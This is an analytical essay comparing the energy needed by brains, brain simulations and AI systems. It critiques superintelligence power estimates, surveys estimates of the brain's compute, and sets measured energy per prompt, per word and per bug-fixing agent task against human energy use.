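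They then scale the power up by the number of neurons. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many as the simulation, so it would take 2.7 megawatts. A human brain has a thousand times as many again, which makes 2.7 gigawatts. Dividing by the 12 watts they assume for a real brain, they conclude that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times as efficient. The simulated brain would still be running 30,000 times too slowly, so they multiply by 30,000 and get a ratio of 2.7 × 10¹³. This goes into an equation for the power that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need:

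E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain and f is the efficiency ratio. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set s to 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and they want the machine to stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees. With G = 1, the result is

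12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W,

or about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which they put at 1.2 × 10¹² watts. With G = 8 billion, it is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's entire output.

Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, not the stated 9 × 10⁸, which would be right for a three-watt brain. Correcting this error lowers f to about 6.5 × 10¹² and the two results to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts. This fourfold difference doesn't change the conclusion, because even the smaller machine would still need nearly 200 times the US capacity.

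The calculation counts the simulation's slowness only once. The 2.7 gigawatts would power a machine that takes eight hours to simulate each second, and running in real time would take nearly 30,000 times as much power, or 78 terawatts. The brain's own wattage doesn't affect the answer, because the calculation divides by it to get f and then multiplies by it again. The equation reduces to the power of a real-time simulation, times the number of people, times three. For an AI that only has to match one person, G and s are both 1 and the answer is 78 terawatts, about eight times Krauss's figure.

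The 78-terawatt estimate is high partly because the simulation it is based on ran on old hardware. The Blue Brain machine used about 185 picojoules per operation, while the supercomputer Frontier uses 12.5, by Stiefel and Coggan's own numbers. Frontier's efficiency alone would cut the estimate to about 5 terawatts.

The level of detail matters much more. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists earlier simulations, several of which used far simpler neurons. One on Japan's K computer had 1.86 billion neurons, 186 times as many as the Blue Brain run, but took 41 minutes per simulated second instead of eight hours. K is also a much bigger machine, so these times don't show the difference in energy use. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their model neurons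 just add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and the synapses never change strength, so the network can't learn. Stiefel and Coggan reject models of this kind, writing that highly simplified neurons and synapses "will certainly not suffice".

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation. They compare an ox with a car, which operate differently but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. Their main reason is the complexity of single neurons. A neuron's behavior depends on the shape of its branches, the state of its proteins and which of its genes are active, among other things, and they think anything as intelligent as a brain must have input-output relationships about as complex. They don't think clever code can avoid this requirement,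 because they consider it neither robust nor flexible.

They allow that a less literal copy might need a thousandth of the power, but say that this would only reduce the problem. By their own equation, however, a thousandth of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts is 0.97 terawatts, which is less than the United States can generate. Such a machine would be extremely expensive, but there would be enough power to run one.

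The comparison with the ox is misleading. Pulling a cart takes the same amount of work whatever pulls it, but the number of steps in a calculation depends on the method used. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same sum in three operations.

Sandberg calls it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. A simpler neuron model, such as Izhikevich's, can cut the energy needed by a factor of 100, and special-purpose hardware can cut it by another factor of 10 to 100. Computers can also do some things directly that neurons can at best approximate, such as inverting a large matrix to find the best connection strengths. Sandberg also cites one network that learned to recognise objects in a week and another that learned to complete analogies in 85 minutes from 1.6 billion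 snippets of text, while children take months or years. These examples are weak evidence because they concern time rather than energy and both networks were narrow. Sandberg admits that nobody can say how much computation thinking needs until somebody understands intelligence.

The AI systems of 2026 are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra solves very hard mathematical problems, and the world's whole energy supply is well short of 78 terawatts. So that work, at least, can't require as much computation as a Blue Brain-style simulation of a mathematician. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains. They say that a machine equals human intelligence only when it replicates the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That definition is reasonable, but the equation then doesn't apply to a machine that does mathematics or bookkeeping as well as a person. Such machines could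 become very common without ever meeting the stricter standard.

Coggan returned to the subject in 2026 in a paper with Chiel and others. They repeat the equation and its conclusion, that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces, without redoing the calculation. They now put the brain's power use at 20 watts, which doesn't change the conclusion. They also say that the brain's efficiency per operation may remain unknown until someone defines a biological unit of computing, a "BioFlop". This is hard to reconcile with the equation, in which f is supposed to be a ratio of such efficiencies. They still say that energy needs alone make "Agent 4", a superintelligent AI in the scenario *AI 2027*, very likely physically impossible on current chips. Most of their paper is about how engineers could copy the brain's ways of saving energy, such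 as keeping most neurons silent most of the time, which could be good advice even if the equation is wrong.

### The cost of simulating or evolving a mind

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield conjectures that simulating a complex system takes more energy than the system itself uses, or e(sim(x)) > e(x), and that the gap grows as the simulation becomes more faithful.

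One example is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A simulated robot with a neural network of about that size uses about 9 joules an hour, while an animal weighing a milligram uses 0.004 joules, around 2,000 times less. The other example is the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee burned about 170 kilocalories in a two-hour game, and Winfield estimates that AlphaGo used around 50,000 times as much energy.

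But AlphaGo does not simulate Lee Sedol. It chooses moves by a different method, so the match shows how inefficient one program was in 2016 but does not test the conjecture. If doing the same task counted as simulating the person, any pocket calculator would refute the conjecture. Winfield may well be right about faithful copies of brains. The problem is treating every AI as a simulation of natural intelligence, an assumption close to Stiefel and Coggan's premise of equal computation.

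Winfield separately estimates the energy needed to create such an AI by simulating evolution, which would not require developers to understand intelligence first. They would simulate a population of creatures, test them, breed from the best and repeat. The total energy is E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. Winfield estimates e at about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) for a human-sized network, which has 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times the complexity of the worm's. Multiplying by a million to cover the population, the generations, the other species that have to evolve alongside and the failed runs gives 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate. Winfield considers the factor of a million very optimistic. By Winfield's lower estimate, natural evolution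 used about 8,000 exajoules to produce humans, counting only the food energy of seven ancestral species.

Winfield's estimate is a good reason not to evolve a mind from scratch, but developers train today's language models by gradient descent instead. Gradient descent calculates from each error how to adjust every parameter, whereas evolution depends on random mutations that happen to help. A 100-megawatt data centre uses 0.00026 exajoules in a month, so Winfield's total would power nearly 400 million training runs of that size.

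Winfield's numbers can also be used to estimate the power needed to run a human-sized network, which matters more for the spread of AI. Scaling up the robot's 9 joules an hour by 10¹⁰ to 10¹² gives 25 megawatts to 2.5 gigawatts. Even the upper figure is only about 1/30,000 of Stiefel and Coggan's 78 terawatts, because Winfield's robot has much simpler neurons.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software and ample memory. That amount may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge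 in sight is made of steel. The number of bricks that would do the same job as the steel is enough, but a better design might use fewer.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on a count of the brain's signals, which he calls the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Lennie's energy budget, which allows for 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, supports the lower part of that range. Synapses therefore receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike's effect gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the 10¹¹ neurons to determine when it fires, which again totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of this range would be enough to run a simple Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many computational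 neuroscientists to think unnecessary.

Carlsmith argues that learning probably fits into the same budget, partly because it involves slower processes. Chemicals that diffuse between cells, the non-neuronal cells called glia and local electric fields may all affect thinking too, but they shouldn't add much to the total because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than spikes.

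Carlsmith disagrees with Stiefel and Coggan about how much of a cell's machinery a model can leave out. Carlsmith thinks a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest. Stiefel and Coggan think the signals depend on so much of the machinery that a model can leave out little of it. Some evidence supports them. Beniaguev and colleagues built a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron, and it needed so much computation that a whole brain of such networks might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often do much the same thing as their neighbours, so modelling each one separately could be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for estimates below the range more convincing than the reasons for estimates above it.

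Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), also works through the functional method, which takes a part of the brain whose task computers can roughly perform and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The retina does more than that, and estimates based on neural networks that predict its output are higher, at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The results therefore run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ calculations a second, a range too wide to tell us much about the power needed.

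Estimates based on the visual cortex span a narrower range, but they rely mostly on guesswork. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, so sorting ten pictures a second, roughly the human pace, takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If sorting pictures occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, and fully matching people would take 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and varying them gives answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

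The Landauer limit sets a very high ceiling of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, or 10¹⁹ if it erased as many as present multiplier circuits do. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more than this but doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because the brain may not work by anything like FLOPs. Sandberg describes an older estimate based on the energy budget. In 1989 Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules that a signal needs to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. That allows 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second, and Merkle settled on an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

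The last method is based on communication. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a huge random network, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It counts every spike that reaches a synapse as one link followed. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Sequoia, the best supercomputer on this benchmark at the time, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain's estimated performance ranged from about equal to Sequoia's to about thirty times higher. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) estimated that brain-level performance cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour and would fall to $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2029.

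Large supercomputers tend to have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, which would give the brain 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The TEPS figure is less independent of estimates of computation than AI Impacts suggests, because Carlsmith's signal count is also based mainly on synapses times firing rate. The conversion adds only the factor of 500 to 600, which reflects how engineers balanced eight supercomputers and may have nothing to do with brains. Nodes in the benchmark also have an average of 32 links, whereas neurons in the brain have several thousand. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 graphics chip and found the chip at least as good. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, at least a hundred times below the figure from the supercomputers.

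Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) inaccurately describes the four methods as converging on 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. This cuts off the bottom of Carlsmith's main range and replaces the top with a number he thought was probably far too high. More recent authors mostly pick a convenient value. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a band from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and warns that the question "has no canonical answer".

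### Watts per brain equivalent

The number of watts these counts require depends on the machine running them. A Rubin accelerator uses 0.05 picojoules per operation at its four-bit rating and about 76 picojoules in 64-bit arithmetic. The table multiplies each estimate by both figures, assuming that the chip always runs at its top speed. The four-bit column is a best case for neural networks. A detailed simulation of ion currents would need much higher numerical precision, so the 64-bit column is more realistic for Stiefel and Coggan. Their row is for matching one person in real time.

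| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power, four-bit | Power, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of the signal count | 10¹³ | 0.5 W | 760 W |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 50 W | 76 kW |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 500 W | 760 kW |
| Carlsmith, top of the signal count | 10¹⁷ | 5 kW | 7.6 MW |
| AI Impacts, converted from TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 500 W to 15 kW | 760 kW to 23 MW |
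| Krauss, as Sandberg reconstructs it | 4 × 10²⁰ | 20 MW | 30 GW |
| Carlsmith, under 10 percent chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 50 MW | 76 GW |
| Stiefel and Coggan, corrected | 4.2 × 10²³ | 21 GW | 32 TW |

The published results are even further apart than the table suggests. Stiefel and Coggan's larger answer, 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, is 1.6 × 10²³ times the 50 watts for Carlsmith's central estimate. That gap is the product of four factors:

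- 24 billion, because their machine has to match 8 billion people three times over, while Carlsmith's has to match one person.
- 420 million for biological detail. The Blue Brain simulation works out to 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s per neuron in real time, and Carlsmith's estimate to 10,000.
- 3,700 for hardware, since the Blue Brain machine used 185 picojoules per operation and Rubin uses 0.05 on four-bit numbers.
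- A little over 4 for the slip in the division and some rounding.

Only the factor of 3,700 reflects chip efficiency. The largest factor comes from the choice of target, and it does not apply when the question is about one worker's job.

People disagree most about the factor for detail, which also matters for much smaller brains. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) puts a fruit fly's brain at 10⁹ FLOP/s counting only the signals between neurons, and at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ counting the processing inside each neuron as well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason. It cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain, from a roadmap that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. At 10³⁰ FLOP/s, even four-bit arithmetic on Rubin chips would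 take 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

This debate is harder to follow because researchers use "emulation" and "simulation" differently. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it reproduces the brain's inner workings at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation if it only has to match the brain's outputs. Stiefel and Coggan use the words nearly the other way round. An AI that does a given range of work as well as a person only has to match outputs for that work, so the highest power estimates don't apply to it. They would apply to copying a particular person's brain if the copy had to include the molecules.

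The low estimates in the table have a different weakness, because they count only FLOP/s and leave out memory. Carlsmith's central estimate would use just 2 percent of one Rubin accelerator's arithmetic capacity. But storing 10¹⁴ connection strengths at four bits each takes 50 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 174 accelerators drawing about 430 kilowatts. With 10¹⁵ connections, these figures would be ten times as large. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips, rather than processing speed, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. In the CerebroSim run, an extreme case, Feng and colleagues sustained 24 quadrillion FLOP/s, only about 1 percent of the peak speed of their 18,432 nodes. They saved memory by regenerating each synapse whenever it was needed, but the model still required at least 4,608 nodes.

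A human-level AI might need fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The 10-trillion-parameter model in NVIDIA's comparisons has a tenth as many parameters as a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has connections. Even so, a machine that does only one person's worth of thinking at a time would waste most of its arithmetic capacity, since the 174 accelerators could do 8,700 times as many operations as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The power needed per brain equivalent therefore depends heavily on how many copies can share the same stored connections, and copies that have each learned different things could share less.

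## Measured energy of AI systems and people doing the same work

If a person and a machine can both do a job, timing the person and metering the machine is enough to compare their energy use, even without knowing how many operations per second a brain performs. Deciding how much to count on each side is harder, because that choice can change which looks more efficient.

### What a meter reading includes

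Accelerators need ordinary processors and memory to prepare data and pass requests along, and the server's fans and power supplies also use electricity. Operators keep spare servers switched on for sudden demand. The building also uses electricity for cooling and power conversion. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 means that the overhead adds 10 percent to the computers' electricity use.

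Published figures for the same model can differ widely because testers draw this boundary in different places. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two measurements of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which imply 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. Some testers count only the graphics chips. Others run one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but leaves much of each chip's capacity unused.

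### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

Elsworth and colleagues at Google metered the servers behind its Gemini chatbot in May 2025. Sensors on the power supplies recorded how much power each server drew, while Google's software logged which model the server was running and how long it was idle. The team multiplied power by time, added the building's energy overhead, and divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer. They found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, close to the 0.31 watt-hours estimated in Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*.

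Accelerators used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours, processors and memory used 0.06, and idle machines and the building used 0.02 each. A narrower count, covering only accelerators in the most efficient tenth of the data centres, gave 0.10 watt-hours. The 0.24 figure excludes the energy used by the internet connection, the user's device and the training of the model.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated their median in an unusual way. They found the average energy per prompt for each of the several models Gemini relies on, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts up the ranking until they reached half the total. The published figure is the average for the model that handled that middle prompt. Suppose 60 percent of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 watt-hours and 40 percent to a large one averaging 5. The published figure would be 0.24, although the average over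 all prompts would be 2.1. Google preferred the median because a small share of very long or inefficiently served prompts pulls the average up. The median makes sense for describing typical use, but we can learn little from it about the hardest requests, which most resemble skilled work.

PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports similar objections from two researchers, Ren and de Vries-Gao, who complained that Google compared its median with their averages and did not show how it calculated the median. Google also left out images and video. The Decoder objected that one "typical" prompt distracts from the billions sent every day. These are fair complaints about what the number leaves out, but they don't show that the measurement is wrong. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that Google metered its energy in production,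 while most other publications rely on theoretical models or small test systems.

Google also reported that the median prompt's energy had fallen 33-fold since May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which together explain nearly all of the fall. The energy needed for the same answer may have fallen by less, because Google trains smaller models to imitate its larger ones, and the published figure drops immediately if the median prompt moves from a large model to a small one. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, write that answers improved over the same year, but also that no independent party has verified the data. Google has since repeated the claim in an environmental report, according to theheartoftech, in *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. The fall covers only one year,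 and nothing suggests that it can recur every year.

### Joules per word

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy people and language models use per word. Prompts would be a poor unit of work because they range from requests for a cooking time to requests for a legal brief. People converse at about 200 words a minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds, and a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules in that time. Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips and allowed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the speakers' brains.

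This comparison counts the brain's full 20 watts, although a speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp argues that a brain can't switch these functions off to talk. Counting only the extra watt or so that concentration adds would give 0.3 joules a word, while counting the whole body, at about 100 watts, would give 30. The benchmark behind the AI figures measures only the graphics chips, and one publication that used it doubled the results to allow for everything else.

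The models' low energy figures also depend on batching, which means processing many requests in one pass. Olin-Ammentorp stresses this because a brain is efficient without batching.

People also produce words unusually quickly in conversation. Someone drafting a careful report at ten words a minute uses 120 joules of brain energy per word. The energy per word of a language model's answer can rise even more, because the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer. Energy per word is therefore a reasonable way to compare people and models in conversation, but not in most other work.

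### An agent fixing bugs

An AI agent is a model that works in steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results, until it marks the job as finished. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of an agent on a server with two NVIDIA Blackwell graphics chips. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They gave it 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task supplies the code and the report, and automatic tests check the repair.

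They read energy counters in the graphics chips and the processors, along with sensors that recorded the power of the whole server. It averaged 1,406 watts:

- 785 watts for the two graphics chips
- 333 watts for the processors
- 14 watts for memory
- 274 watts for fans, power conversion and other parts

A reading from the graphics chips alone would have missed 44 percent of the total.

Each task took an average of 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours), equivalent to about 35 minutes of running time at 1,406 watts. This excludes building cooling. Applying Google's average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 would raise the total to about 905 watt-hours.

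The same server also answered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. It used 87 watt-hours (313 kilojoules) per problem when the model reasoned at length first, and 49 watt-hours (178 kilojoules) with that mode off. Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, in which a contestant's brain uses 4 watt-hours and the whole body 20. The server used more energy than the whole body in both modes, though it needed only about four minutes per problem. It wrote around 10,500 tokens per problem, nearly all of them working, since an AIME answer is a single whole number below 1,000.

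Luo and colleagues then ran the same model as a chatbot with many users. At two tokens per word, all their results can stand beside the 6 joules of a person talking:

| Work on the same server | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, 16 requests arriving each second | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| Chat, 1 request arriving each second | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| AIME problems, one at a time | 29.8 | 60 |
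| Bug fixing, one agent | 58.4 | 117 |

With the same model and chips, the machine on its busiest setting therefore uses less than a third as much energy per word as a person speaking, and about 20 times as much when only one agent is using it.

The agent used 63 times as much energy per token as the busiest chat server. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of batching, the growing amount of text the agent has to reread, and the time the chips spend waiting for commands to finish. The lack of batching appears to matter most. The mathematics problems also ran one at a time, but without commands or a long history, and they used 32 times as much energy per token as busy chat, so everything specific to the agent only doubled that figure. Waiting can't explain much of the doubling. The graphics chips drew about 800 watts while generating text and 150 while waiting, so an average of 785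 means they were waiting only a few percent of the time.

If sharing a server saved as much energy for agents as for chat, the 830 watt-hours would fall to about 26. That estimate is probably too low, because agents' long histories take up memory, so fewer agents fit on a server. According to Microsoft's study, long agentic queries are likely to lose some of the benefit for this reason.

### The same repair by a person

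Comparing the 830 watt-hours with a person's energy use requires an estimate of how long a person takes to fix the same kind of bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports professional developers' estimates for 500 repairs: 196 would take under 15 minutes, 259 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 over an hour. These estimates assume an experienced engineer who already knows the code, and they may be too low. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a small check in which METR had engineers make four of the "under 15 minutes" repairs. The repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, an average of 46. An hour is therefore a reasonable round estimate for a typical task, and 15 minutes is a low one.

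The table multiplies both times by several measures of a person's power use:

| What counts as the person's energy | Power | 15-minute task | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for concentrating | 1 W | 0.25 Wh | 1 Wh |
| Brain | 20 W | 5 Wh | 20 Wh |
| Body | 100 W | 25 Wh | 100 Wh |
| Body and a laptop | 150 W | 38 Wh | 150 Wh |
| Body all year, charged to working hours | 500 W | 125 Wh | 500 Wh |
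| Share of humanity's energy use | 2,300 W | 575 Wh | 2,300 Wh |
| The same share all year, charged to working hours | 11,400 W | 2,900 Wh | 11,400 Wh |

The rows for working hours assume 220 eight-hour days a year. That is 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, so each working hour accounts for about five hours of a person's energy use. The per-person share of humanity's energy use comes from Winfield's estimate of the energy evolution required, which implies about 500 exajoules a year for the world in 2010. Divided among nearly seven billion people, that is 2,300 watts each, including energy for farms, transport, heating and factories. Household electricity is a much narrower measure. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) cites 863 kilowatt-hours a month for an American household, or about 1,200 watts shared by everyone living there.

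On a one-hour task, the engineer's brain uses about a fortieth of the agent's energy, and the body uses an eighth. The person still uses less if the laptop is counted, or if the whole year's food is attributed to working hours. If the person's share of humanity's energy use is included, the person uses 2.8 times as much as the agent. If the task takes only 15 minutes, the person uses less even with that share included, and the agent uses less only if the full year's share is attributed to working hours.

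The agent's energy advantage on the one-hour task shrinks if its energy is also counted as fuel. Humanity's 500 exajoules is mostly fuel, while the agent's 830 watt-hours is electricity. A power station that turns half its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 1,800 watt-hours of fuel to run the agent and cool the building, only a little less than the person's 2,300.

Anand makes a similar comparison for longer office tasks, which take people about seven hours. The brain uses roughly 135 watt-hours in that time, and Anand estimates that AI agents use 50 to 500 for the same tasks. An agent could therefore use less or more energy than the brain, but the whole body would use about 670 watt-hours, which is above the agents' entire range. The longer human times here make the agents compare better, but their energy use is estimated rather than measured.

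Which row to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. The brain's 20 watts suits a comparison of two ways of processing information, though the energy for the server's fans should then arguably be counted, just as the energy for the person's blood supply should. The share of humanity's energy use shows how much energy a society uses to have skilled workers available. Neither helps much in estimating how far AI could spread, because an engineer whose task goes to an agent still eats, travels and heats a home, so society's energy use rises by nearly the full 830 watt-hours. The human rows would matter for the total only if the spread of AI changed the number of people or how they live.

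### Failed attempts and unequal work

The 830 watt-hours is the energy for one attempt, successful or not. Luo and colleagues do not report how many bugs their agent fixed. Dividing 830 by the agent's success rate would give the average energy per successful repair, which would be 1,660 watt-hours if it fixed half the bugs.

*AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents on consumer devices, shows how much the success rate and the size of the machine can matter. Its agent ran a different Qwen model and solved 18.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified. A failed attempt used 3 watt-hours, about 3 percent of a laptop battery. If successful attempts use about the same, the agent uses 16 watt-hours per solved task across the whole set, slightly less than the engineer's brain uses in an hour. But it left about four in five bugs unrepaired, and running it again won't necessarily fix them. An energy figure means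 even less when the models solve almost none of their tasks, a criticism that *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) makes of an earlier energy study of small models.

A repair can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had once accepted, and approved only 68 percent. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were untidy, some broke other code and some didn't fix the bug. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would. They also dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

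If, hypothetically, an agent passed the tests on 60 percent of tasks and half of those repairs were acceptable, each acceptable repair would take nearly 2,800 watt-hours. A person who took one hour would then use less energy than the agent, even counting a full share of humanity's energy use. The person may sometimes fail too, so a fair test would measure the energy both used until each had produced an accepted repair. Luo and colleagues' study and the human timings come from separate groups working under different conditions, so they can't be used for that test.

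Some models were also trained on the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. A model that has memorized a repair may need fewer steps, and so less energy, than it would for a new bug.

Using more energy also does not reliably improve the work. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on five software tasks, using a single query, one agent or several cooperating agents. Teams of agents used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query on average. The single query was still the most accurate on four of the five tasks, and teams did best only at finding security flaws.

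### Frontier models and physical work

Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on two graphics cards. The most capable models are probably much larger, and outsiders can't measure their energy use. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can count tokens exactly but have to estimate the energy. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of personal use in mid-2026. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens of processing. The estimated energy use was 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. This is 150 watt-hours per prompt, about 600 times Google's median. Averaged over the eight weeks, it is about 125 watts, slightly more than a human body uses.

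About 96 percent of those tokens were text that the model had already processed. At every step, an agent sends back the whole conversation so far, including the files it has read. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the earlier text, so the model doesn't have to process it again. The model must still fetch those results from memory for each new token it writes. Hausfather assumed that a stored token takes 10 percent of the energy of a new one, because Anthropic charges 10 percent of the price. Prices can be a poor guide to energy, and the range allows for anything from 1 to 25 percent.

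Vartziotis and colleagues found an even wider range for ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. The 752 logged jobs used almost a billion tokens. EcoLogits, a widely used estimator that bases the chips' energy use only on the tokens a model writes, gave a total of 10 kilowatt-hours, or 13 watt-hours per job. The team's own method, which includes the energy used to reread stored text, gave about 250 kilowatt-hours, or 330 watt-hours per job. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long. Rereading accounts for about 90 percent of the higher estimate, and the team had fitted that part of its method to requests of 500 tokens, while the engineer's conversations were hundreds of times longer.

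Hausfather's token log had a similar make-up, with calls of similar length. Scaling the two estimates to its 3.2 billion tokens would give roughly 30 and 800 kilowatt-hours, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Hausfather's range. Both per-job estimates are lower than the 830 watt-hours used by the much smaller Qwen model. Sharing servers may explain this, or the jobs may have been shorter.

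Energy use also differs between users. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, scaled up published estimates for ordinary queries to get 41 watt-hours for a median Claude Code session. Hausfather's median session used about 600 watt-hours, but it made over a hundred calls to the model, compared with 24 in Couch's. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, reports on a study from the South Korean university KAIST in which some agent queries used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot.

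Even an exact token count can rank systems wrongly by energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* measured three ways of organising programming agents, and the one that processed the fewest tokens used the most energy. An energy estimate for a frontier model based only on its token count could therefore be far too high or far too low.

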